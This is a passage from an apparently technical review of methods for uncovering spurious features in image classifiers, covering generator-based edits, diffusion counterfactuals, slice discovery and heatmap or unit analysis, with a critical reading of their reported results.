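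Suppose the classifier has to say whether a person is wearing glasses. Detect generates a random face and needs to know which of the 9,088 channels affect the answer. Trying each one would take 9,088 separate runs of the classifier. Instead, Detect calculates the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as each channel changes, for all channels together by working backwards through the classifier and the generator. A single gradient can be erratic, so Detect adds a little random noise to the channels ten times and averages the results:

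$$\alpha_i^{(t)} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{\partial F_t\big(G(s^{(j)})\big)}{\partial s_i^{(j)}}$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th noisy copy of the channel settings, $s_i$ is the group of channels in layer $i$, $G$ is the generator, and $F_t$ is the classifier's logit for class $t$. The result, $\alpha_i^{(t)}$, measures how sensitive the logit is to each channel in layer $i$. Detect keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer and the 5 most sensitive in each of the finest layers.

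Screening by gradient takes about 6 seconds per face and requires access to the classifier's internals. A tester without that access can change each channel slightly in turn, which Chen and colleagues also tried. This took 140 seconds, and the channels it selected lowered the logit by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.58 for those selected using averaged gradients.

Next, Detect moves each selected channel by a fixed 10 units in the direction that should make the classifier less certain. Chen and colleagues chose this size so that the change would be visible without spoiling the image. A channel counts as influential if the logit falls by more than 40% of its original value.

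A glasses classifier has a single logit $y$, and its probability for "glasses" is $1/(1+e^{-y})$. Suppose a face has a logit of 5, which is a probability of 99.3%, and a channel has a sensitivity of 0.3. If the sensitivity stayed the same throughout the push, the logit would fall by 3, to 2. This 60% drop would make the channel influential, but the probability would still be 88%, and the classifier would still output "glasses". For a face with a logit of 0.5, a drop of just over 0.2 is enough to make the channel influential, although it lowers the probability only from 62% to 57%.

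The 40% threshold detects dependence, so a channel can pass it without ever causing a wrong answer. SEFAR's test was stricter in this respect because it counted only images on which the network broke its requirement.

### A vision-language model decides what is relevant

Detect then checks whether an influential channel changes the glasses or something else. It gives the VLM a strip of three pictures: the original face, the edited face, and a mask highlighting where they differ. It prompts the VLM to judge only whether the relevant attribute, here the glasses, has changed. Detect repeats this for several faces edited with the same channel and labels the channel by majority vote. Chen and colleagues count an edit as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses, even if it also slightly alters the eyebrows or nearby shading.

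Their term for a requirement-independent feature is "task-irrelevant". Such a feature, $\phi$, is spurious if

$$\exists (x, x') \text{ such that } x \sim_\phi x' \text{ and } \big|F_t(x') - F_t(x)\big| > \tau$$

where $x \sim_\phi x'$ means that the two images differ only in $\phi$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, here 40% of the size of the original logit. One such pair is enough. The procedure is looser than the definition in one way, because a majority vote can label a channel irrelevant even if it removed the glasses from a few of the faces.

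To choose a VLM, Chen and colleagues compared several models' answers with human judgements. On Amazon's crowdwork platform, 69 people answered 1,069 questions, some about whether an edit had changed the relevant attribute and others about the correct label for an edited image. The VLMs agreed with people less often on the first kind of question, which determines whether a feature counts as spurious. The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small, cheap model that was among the best on those questions. Glasses are easy to study this way because anyone can see whether a face has them. For dog breeds, Chen and colleagues left out the relevance step because they didn't trust a general-purpose VLM to judge it.

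They left it out for cars too, because their car generator draws only cars and they assumed that nothing it changed could be relevant to a car detector. The features they found for the detector YOLOv8, which included colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint, do look irrelevant. But the assumption isn't entirely safe, because some of the vehicles in the study's car photographs could pass for either cars or trucks. On those photographs, the detector scored 97.6% when "truck" also counted as correct and 78.8% when it didn't. If a channel made a car look more like a truck, it would be correct for the detector's "car" score to fall, but Detect would still report a spurious feature.

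### Two glasses classifiers with almost the same accuracy

The main experiment compared two classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One was ResNet50, a convolutional network whose layers the researchers all retrained for the task. The other was SWAG ViT, a transformer, in which they left the pretrained layers unchanged and trained only a small part on top. They ran Detect on both, using 88 random starting points:

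| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential edited images: relevant | 329 | 55 |
| Influential edited images: spurious | 86 | 113 |
| Channels labelled relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Channels labelled spurious | 36 | 56 |
| Different channels | 94 | 60 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The relevance ratio is the fraction of influential channels that are relevant. By this measure, ResNet50 depends mostly on the glasses themselves, while SWAG ViT depends more on other things. The top spurious features for SWAG ViT were mostly properties of the whole image or face, such as lighting intensity, exposure and face width. For ResNet50 they were more local, and included eyebrow height, clothing and frame style.

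A tester might not think to list eyebrow height or exposure. Frame style is harder to interpret. It is requirement-independent, but a channel that makes the frames thinner may lower the logit simply because the glasses are harder to see.

Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG ViT's unchanged layers kept it from adapting fully to the task. That may be right, but the two networks also differ in their architecture and in the data they were first trained on, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. (The researchers also ran SpRAy, which groups heatmaps of the pixels a classifier relies on, but many of its maps highlighted the area around the glasses, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was the glasses or something next to them.)

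The table also leaves out channels that were influential for only one image. This removes 142 of 236 channels for ResNet50 and 390 of 450 for SWAG ViT. The ratio of 0.41 therefore describes a small minority of the channels SWAG ViT responded to.

### Channels that appear to have both labels

The relevant and spurious channel counts add up to more than the number of different channels. For ResNet50, 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels make 104, but there were only 94 different channels. For SWAG ViT, 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels make 95, but there were only 60. The counts of edited images add up correctly, to 415 for ResNet50 and 168 for SWAG ViT.

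Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. If each channel received one label by majority vote, it shouldn't exist. The simplest explanation is that the table counts a channel as relevant if it changed the glasses in at least one influential image, and as spurious if it changed only something else in at least one other. Some channels would then appear in both rows, and subtraction gives their number:

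| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 58 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 35 |
| Spurious only | 26 | 21 |
| Total | 94 | 60 |

On this reading, more than half of SWAG ViT's channels changed the glasses on some faces and something else on others, and only 4 of the 60 were always relevant. A channel might thicken the frames on a person who wears glasses and darken the eyebrows on a person who doesn't. The VLM could also have labeled similar edits differently on different faces. Either way, a tester can't assume that a channel controls one consistent feature, and should look at its effect on many faces before naming it.

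The published ratios use the inflated totals, 104 and 95, as their denominators. If each channel had only one label, ResNet50's ratio would be between 58/94 and 68/94 (0.62 to 0.72), and SWAG ViT's between 4/60 and 39/60 (0.07 to 0.65). These ranges overlap slightly, so the channel counts alone don't show which classifier depends more on the glasses. The edited images are better evidence. The glasses changed in 79% of the images that shifted ResNet50's output, compared with 33% for SWAG ViT. ResNet50 therefore probably depends more on the glasses, and the gap may be wider than the published ratios suggest.

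### Diffusion models in place of StyleGAN

A StyleGAN model generates one kind of subject, and StylEx needs a new StyleGAN model for each classifier. Diffusion models can generate a much wider range of scenes. They learn to remove noise from images, and they make a new image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. But they don't have a set of channels like StyleGAN's, so researchers have had to find other ways to choose what to change.

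One option is to use the classifier's output to guide the generator. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) starts from a photograph and a target class, adds noise to the photograph, and then removes the noise in steps. Each step adjusts the image to raise the classifier's probability for the target class while keeping the image close to the original. The result shows roughly what would have to change in the photograph to change the classifier's decision. The same diffusion model works for any classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

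In an article for Machine Learning for Science, the researchers give an example of a hidden feature found in this way. When they changed an image towards the class "bee", the result contained flowers but no bees. Many of the training images for "bee" contained flowers, and the classifier had learned to answer "bee" for flowers alone.

Most classifiers respond to tiny changes that people can't see, and steering by such a classifier produced images that looked almost the same as the original. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist such changes. Each step follows the direction that most raises the second classifier's score, but stays within 30 degrees of the direction that most raises the tested classifier's score. Each step still moves towards a higher score from the tested classifier, but the second classifier helps determine which visible features appear,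 so a flower in the result could partly reflect what the second classifier has learned. The method also changes everything at once, and a person has to work out which change mattered. In a study with 20 people, participants found the changes meaningful in 62% of the images.

DiffEx starts from words instead. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, give a VLM some sample images and have it write a tree of features, from broad ones such as "beard" to narrow ones such as "goatee". A diffusion-based editor then adds each feature to a set of images. In the version published in 2025, Kazimi and colleagues score a feature $s$ by how far it moves the average logit:

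$$I(s) = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C\big(g(x_i,s),y\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i,y)\right|$$

where $g(x_i,s)$ is image $x_i$ after the edit and $C(\cdot,y)$ is the logit for class $y$. DiffEx keeps the highest-scoring broad features, tries the narrower ones below them, and continues with a narrower feature only if it scores higher than the one above it.

This saves a great deal of editing, but it can miss features. If a feature raises the logit by 2 in half the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its score is zero. DiffEx also never tests a narrow feature with a strong effect if the broad feature above it has a weak one. For example, it could miss teal if colour changes in general had little effect.

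DiffEx showed that adding a collar made a classifier more likely to label an animal a dog rather than a cat. The researchers suspect that dogs wore collars more often than cats did in the training photographs. DiffEx also works on whole scenes, which are difficult for a StyleGAN trained on a single kind of object. For example, editing out the decoration on a plate made a classifier more likely to label the meal fast food.

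Kazimi and colleagues report that people correctly identified the edited feature 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. The comparison is biased towards DiffEx, because the 35 participants saw the feature's name next to the DiffEx image but were given no name for StylEx. The names still save the tester some work in practice. However, DiffEx loses part of what made the channels attractive, because all its features come from the VLM's list. These features are new to the tester, but unlike SEFAR's trees, the list has no placeholder for features it doesn't name.

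### Ranking unnamed directions with a diffusion model

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, a system that combines the wide range of images a diffusion model can draw with a search that doesn't require naming features in advance. DiDAE uses CLIP, a widely used network that summarises an image as a list of numbers, and a dictionary of 6,144 directions in which that list can change. Other researchers had already published the dictionary, which was learned without labels. DiDAE shifts an image's numbers along one direction, as far as the most extreme value found in real images, and a diffusion model draws the result.

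Drawing thousands of edits for every image would take too long, so DiDAE first fits a linear approximation of the classifier and keeps only the directions that the approximation uses. It draws an edit if the approximation predicts that the decision will change. The edit passes if the real classifier changes its decision and, when CLIP processes the new image, the number that the edit was meant to change has moved the intended way. DiDAE ranks the directions by how many edits pass.

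Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. Graffiti and railway tracks ranked near the top. Earlier work had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The tracks direction passed both tests on 40 images. Its automatic name was slightly wrong, because the images showed that the relevant feature was a central view along a track receding into the distance. Two other directions, "bin" and "travelling", had more misleading names. Both changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the classifier to change its answer.

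The tracks result is a fairly convincing clue. It comes from the real classifier's decisions, and retraining the classifier on the edited images raised its average accuracy across groups with and without tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which suggests a real but small dependence on tracks. The second test confirms that the intended number changed, but it doesn't rule out that the diffusion model also changed other things, such as the shape of the freight car.

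A tester can run DiDAE on ordinary photographs without training a generator by using the published dictionary and a ready-made diffusion model. Bender and colleagues report that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than methods that use the classifier's gradients to steer each image.

### Features the generator can't draw or can't separate

This search can only find features that the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues could not analyse 9 of the 40 attributes in the StyleSpace study, including baldness and necklaces, because they were too rare in the generated faces. If a classifier depended on baldness, a search of that generator would probably not reveal it. Detect keeps its faces close to the average, which improves their quality but makes unusual features even rarer. If a car generator was trained on almost no teal cars, it may have no channel that paints a car teal. An empty search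 result would then not show whether the classifier depends on teal.

Mixed features are harder to notice because the search still returns a result, though possibly under the wrong name. Wu and colleagues looked for channels that controlled a single attribute and found none for 10 of the 26 attributes they tried. Most of the failures involved attributes that go together in photographs, such as high cheekbones and smiling. The classifiers they used for their measurements also mixed attributes. For example, the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man's face. The channels' score of 0.75 is therefore approximate.

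Diffusion models have this problem too. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a text prompt doesn't specify which properties cause which. The editing model relies instead on correlations in its training images, so even a small edit can cause unwanted changes. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in DiffEx. When they asked 50 people to rate how well its edits avoided unrelated changes, the average was about 3.2 out of 5.

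StylEx and DiffEx both found that glasses make a classifier judge a face to be older, but the second finding may not confirm the first. Wu and colleagues list wrinkles, beards and gender as attributes related to glasses in StyleGAN's faces. If both generators learned from photographs in which people with glasses tend to be older, both may add a few wrinkles along with the glasses, and the classifier may be responding to the wrinkles.

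## Comparing the images a classifier gets right and wrong

A slice is a group of images that share a property and on which the network's error rate is unusual. Slice discovery aims to find such groups when nobody has labelled the property. It starts from real, labelled photographs, so it isn't limited to what an image generator can produce. The tester needs the images, their labels and the network's outputs, but many methods don't need access to the network's internals.

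Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with a vehicle close ahead, and the network wrongly accelerates on 50 of them, an error rate of 5%. Forty of the images show a tunnel, and the network fails on 16 of those, or 40%. It fails on 34 of the other 960, or 3.5%. If the images were labeled by background, the tester could find the problem by tabulating the error rate for each background. Without those labels, the tester has to identify the tunnel group from the images themselves.

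Most methods do this in three steps. An embedding network first turns each image into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to images with similar content. A clustering algorithm then groups images by both their content and the errors the tested network makes on them. Finally, a person or another model names what the images in each group share. Grouping by errors alone would put all 50 failures together, though only 16 of them show a tunnel. Grouping by content alone might divide the images by type of road, with about the same error rate in every group.

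### Domino: clustering by content and error

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that many later studies use as their point of comparison. Domino gets its lists of numbers from CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text and can represent both in the same way. It then assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has a typical region of CLIP's number space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino adjusts the slices to make the observed data as probable as possible, by maximising

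$$\ell = \sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ is slice $j$, and $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the embedding, true label and predicted label of image $i$. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the errors count in the grouping. Domino groups images by content alone when $\gamma$ is zero, and mostly by label and prediction when it is very high.

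To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class. In the tunnel example, this would remove what all images of close vehicles share and leave what is special about the tunnel. Domino then picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But the slices had three causes: some were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some came from a spurious correlation. For photographs with a spurious correlation, Domino's clustering did worse than simply sorting the images by true label and prediction, ignoring their content.

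The simple method probably did well because a strong dependence on one feature causes most of the errors of a certain kind. If a bird detector relies on the sky, most of its false alarms will be skies without birds, so clustering has little left to separate. Naming the feature is harder. For the correlation slices, Domino ranked the right word or a synonym first in 41% of cases and in its top ten in 55%.

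### FACTS: strengthening the bias first

A large network can rely on the background and still classify unusual images correctly because it has also learned the exceptions, so there are few errors to group. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training a second, deliberately more biased network on the same data.

They do this with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes the network towards simple rules. In one of their datasets, about 95% of the images with grass show birds. A network can easily learn to predict "bird" from grass, but it will then fail on a bird over water. To choose the penalty, they train networks at several strengths and measure the probability each gives to the correct label. They keep the strength at which this probability varies most within a class, since the network is then confidently right on typical images and confidently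 wrong on exceptions.

The penalty had a large effect. An ordinary network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on training images that fit the correlation than on those that did not. For the more biased network, the gap was 23 points.

FACTS then clusters each class separately, using CLIP's embeddings and the biased network's logits. The table gives the precision at 10, which is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known slice:

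| Dataset | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% correlation | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The first two datasets are easy because each class has at most one group of exceptions, whereas each class in NICO++ has five. A bird, for example, may appear over water, on rock or in dim light. Much of the gain came from using the full logits. When the method used only the predicted label, as Domino does, precision on the last dataset fell from 0.62 to 0.38.

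FACTS has a drawback for testing a finished network, because its clusters come from a different network. They reveal correlations that a network could exploit, but not whether the finished network does. The tester still has to measure the finished network's errors on each slice, and those errors may be few.

### Bias-to-Text: comparing words instead of clusters

Bias-to-Text skips the clustering. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, use a captioning model to describe the images of a class that the classifier gets wrong. A program then extracts common keywords from the captions. Some of these, such as "bird", describe the whole class, so they score each keyword $a$ by comparing the wrong images with the right ones:

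$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where sim is the average similarity that CLIP finds between the word and the images. For a classifier that had learned to associate waterbirds with water, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09.

Kim and colleagues support this score by showing that it has a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy on the images that match a keyword. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their measure of accuracy also uses CLIP's similarity to separate right images from wrong ones, which makes the two numbers almost bound to correlate. If CLIP misjudges which images contain bamboo, both will be wrong.

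The method found plausible features that were not on any list. Among ImageNet photographs of ants that CLIP misclassified as bees, the keyword was "flower". This is consistent with the images of flowers without bees that Augustin and colleagues obtained from a different classifier. The method also found cases in which the classifier was not at fault. The keyword "bee" appeared for images labelled "fly" because some of them showed bees. "Desk" appeared for computer mice because the photographs also contained desktop computers, and either label would have been reasonable.

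### Looking at parts of the image

Domino, FACTS and Bias-to-Text all describe whole images, so they can miss a small object. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) first hides the parts of each image that a heatmap marks as unimportant to the classifier, then runs the same three methods on what remains. Precision rose by 5 to 6 percentage points for Bias-to-Text, by 4 to 6 for FACTS on NICO++, and by 0 to 3 for Domino. The heatmaps don't help with features that affect the whole image, such as a change in brightness between two cameras. This method would be a poor choice for finding the dependence on lighting that SEFAR found in the driving network.

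Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RaVL*, went further and clustered regions of images. Their method is for VLMs that classify an image by matching it to the names of the classes. For each cluster of similar regions, such as flowers, RaVL looks at the misclassified images and checks how often the region that best matches the wrong label belongs to that cluster. It discards clusters with a low share. It ranks the rest by how much accuracy differs between images with and without the feature, adding up the size of this gap over the classes:

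$$G = w\,(p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}), \qquad w = \frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}, n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two accuracies within a class, and $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of images. The weight $w$ lowers the rank of rare features. In the example, accuracy is 36.5 points lower in tunnels, but $w$ is only 0.08, so the weighted gap is 2.9 points. A background that appears in half the images and lowers accuracy by 4 points would rank higher. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to explain most of the errors, but less so if a rare failure could cause a crash.

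In 654 tests with planted correlations, RaVL's average precision at 10 was 61.8%, compared with 17.1% for Domino. Varma and colleagues report a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, which was random selection at 21.2%. All four earlier methods scored below random selection. The tests were designed for finding parts of images, which puts methods that group whole images at a disadvantage. In the 168 tests with the strongest correlations, RaVL reached 91.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method.

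### AdaVision: a person steers the search

An automatic method can only group the errors in the test set it receives. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, let a person search for failures in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images. The person types a topic, such as "stop sign", and their tool, AdaVision, uses CLIP to retrieve matching images and runs the network on them. The person marks some results as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search combines the topic with the images that failed, so it returns more images like them. When a topic stops producing failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones based on the topics that have produced the most failures.

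Forty people with training in machine learning tried AdaVision on image classification, object detection and captioning. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that searched only for the words they typed. For example, one classifier tended to predict "microwave" whenever an image showed a kitchen countertop, and Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

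Gao and colleagues also compared 30 topics from AdaVision with 30 from each of two versions of Domino. For each topic, they collected 50 new images that matched the description and measured how often the network failed:

| Source of the topics | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| The class name alone | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first version | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second version | 7.3% | 25.5% |
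| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

They summarise this as a failure rate two to three times as high, though for ViT-H/14, the stronger network, it is more than three times as high. The averages leave out Domino's topics that made no sense or didn't mention the right object. These were 62% of the topics from Domino's first version and 33% of those from its second.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a person involved. Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. At ViT-H/14's error rate of about 11%, that left roughly six errors per class from which to propose five topics. AdaVision's users had billions of images from LAION-5B, and the researchers kept the five topics per class with the most failures. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes. The failures do seem to be real and not peculiar to LAION-5B, though, since ViT-H/14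 also failed on about 23% of images from a Google search for the same topics.

### How well do people identify the weak group?

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built a test called SpotCheck in which they know all of a network's weak groups. The network must detect whether a picture of simple shapes contains a square. The researchers choose one or more combinations of features, such as a square with a circle, and mislabel every training image that has one of them. The trained network gets almost all of those images wrong and about 99% of the others right.

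They counted a weak group as found if a method returned sets of images that mostly belonged to it and that together covered most of it. For the pictures of shapes, "most" meant at least 80%. They repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered the threshold to 50%. PlaneSpot is their own method, which compresses the network's internal representation of each image to two numbers before clustering:

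| Method | Weak groups found, shapes | Weak groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with the easier threshold. They also did worse when a network had several weak groups, often because they merged two groups into one. Even these results may overstate how well the methods work, because failures are easier to detect when a network fails on nearly every image in a group than when it fails on 40% of them.

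A set of images is only useful if someone can work out what it shows. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe the group on which an object detector did badly. The sets came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of errors. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general.

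The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The result with random errors shows that people can often guess a difficult kind of image without any clustering. Three students saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot.

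A set that looked consistent was no more likely than average to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted what the student had written, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% overall. This happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 driving images show suburban streets and the network fails on 9 of them. A method might return those 9 as a slice. Because they look so consistent, a tester might conclude that the network performs poorly on suburban streets, when its error rate there is only 3%. The tester can avoid this mistake by collecting all the images that fit the description, including the ones the network got right, and counting the errors again, which is simple but takes work.

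### An error group does not identify the cause

Even with an accurate count, the tester learns only that the network fails more often in tunnels. Tunnels are dark, they have rows of lamps, they hide the sky, and the car ahead usually has its lights on. The network could depend on any of these, or on several together. The tester could compare bright tunnels with dark ones, but with only 40 tunnel images, there would soon be only a few images in each comparison.

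The images a classifier gets wrong may also just be harder, like those of the seals on beaches. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, all three students who saw one set wrote that the detector missed broccoli on pizza. The detector's decision may depend on the pizza, or the broccoli may just be small and partly covered. To find out which, a tester has to change the pizza without changing the broccoli.

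### Features that cause no errors in the test set

Slice discovery can also miss a dependence. The network that judges distance only by the colour of the car fails on pale cars that are close and dark cars that are far away, and a tester who groups these errors will probably notice the colour. But if all the close cars in the test set were dark and all the far ones pale, the network would make no errors to group. The better a spurious feature predicts the label in the available images, the harder it is to find with this method.

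Making the network more biased does not solve this. In the dataset where FACTS worked, the correlation held for 95% of the images, and the method relied on the 5% that contradicted it. Without such exceptions, the more biased network would also have a perfect score. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair method that has the same limit, even though it doesn't rely on errors. The method looks for images whose internal representation is closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. If a class has no such images, the method leaves that class out of the calculation.

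The only solution is to get images that have the feature without the label, or the label without the feature, either by editing or from another source. When Kim and colleagues ran an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from countries with different incomes, it failed on many objects from poorer homes. The keyword for wardrobes was "cave", because many of them stood in dark rooms. A tester with only photographs from rich countries would have had none of these errors to compare. Suitable exceptions are more likely to exist among AdaVision's five billion images, but a person or GPT-3 still has to think of a topic that leads to them.

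## Reading features from inside the network

If colour and distance agree in every test image, a network that estimates distance from the car's colour makes no errors that a tester could group. Its internal activations may still reveal the problem. An activation is the number that one unit of the network computes for an image, and in most classifiers each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer before the output. Suppose one unit responds to large vehicles and another to dark paint. For a dark car close ahead, the vehicle unit has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5 towards the answer "close", while the paint unit has an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 1.2. The network answers correctly, but size adds only 3.0 to the logit, while paint adds 3.6.

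Researchers can search for unknown features by breaking a network's activations into parts, working out which parts drive a class's score, and looking at the images or regions in which those parts are most active. The tester usually needs access to the network's internals, but doesn't need a list of suspected features.

### Grouping heatmaps

An early method traces the score all the way back to the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It begins by making a heatmap for each image that divides the class's score among the pixels. The score starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, and each unit passes its share to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

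$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If a unit with a share of 4 received 6 from one unit and 2 from another, those two units get shares of 3 and 1. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. It links each image to the images with the most similar heatmaps and looks for sets of images that have few links to each other. A person can then look at a few heatmaps from each group instead of thousands. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended this method by plotting the images on a two-dimensional map, using coordinates computed during clustering, so that a person can look for groups by eye.

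Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images. The classifier was an older type, not a neural network. SpRAy sorted the heatmaps into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, highlighted a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse photographs carried. To confirm the tag's effect, the researchers cut it out, which lowered the score for "horse", and added it to a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

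Removing the tag barely changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photographs, but this network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the photographs square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. After they found it using SpRAy, they changed the padding, and the network's output changed strongly.

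The tag and the padding are easy cases because each has its own place in the image. A heatmap shows which part of the image the network used, but not which feature of that part. If a driving network depended on the colour of the car ahead, the heatmap would highlight the car, as it would if the network used the car's size. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that clustering the shares in a deeper layer can help, because the network may represent colour and shape separately there. But they found that SpRAy struggled when features were complex or when very few images contradicted the correlation. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people notice an unfamiliar feature in a heatmap at all.

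### Asking people about a network's units

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from the units of the last layer instead of the pixels. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, because the units of such networks often match things that people can see. To find the units that matter for a class, they averaged each unit's activation over the images that the network assigns to the class, then multiplied that average by the unit's weight for the class. This is the calculation in the example of the dark car, averaged over many images. They deliberately did not use the network's errors.

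They took the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 unit-class pairs. For each pair, five crowd workers saw the images that activated the unit most, with heatmaps, and judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the workers marked 160 pairs as spurious, spread over 93 classes. The spurious features included fingers for "band aid" and flowers for "butterfly". A second group of workers checked whether each spurious unit responded to the same thing across 65 images of its class, and agreed that it did in 95% of cases.

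These units belong to the specially trained network, so they don't prove that any other network uses the same features. Singla and Feizi therefore tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the regions that the units had marked:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $z$ is random noise, $m$ is a mask with values from 0 to 1 that marks the region, $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. They chose noise because the network had never seen images with blacked-out regions, and a fall in accuracy could then have come from the black patch itself. The noise was weak enough for a person to still recognise everything in the image.

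The clearest result was for "drake", a male duck. The network classified 95.4% of drake images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The core regions serve as a rough control, because if noise alone caused the large drops, it would have caused them there too. The masks differ in size, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the total amount of noise similar. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

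The workers' votes are less reliable than the noise test. For "space bar", they marked all five units as spurious, including one for the surrounding keys. Those keys aren't part of the space bar, but a person might also struggle to recognise one without them. The method is also limited to features with a location, and Singla and Feizi warn that it might miss features such as gender, which a heatmap can't outline. Five units out of 2,048 is also a small sample, particularly as spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three.

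### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as tunnels and tyres, so the images that activate it may have nothing in common. Researchers therefore look for directions in the network's activations, each combining many units. A direction that represents a visual feature is called a concept vector.

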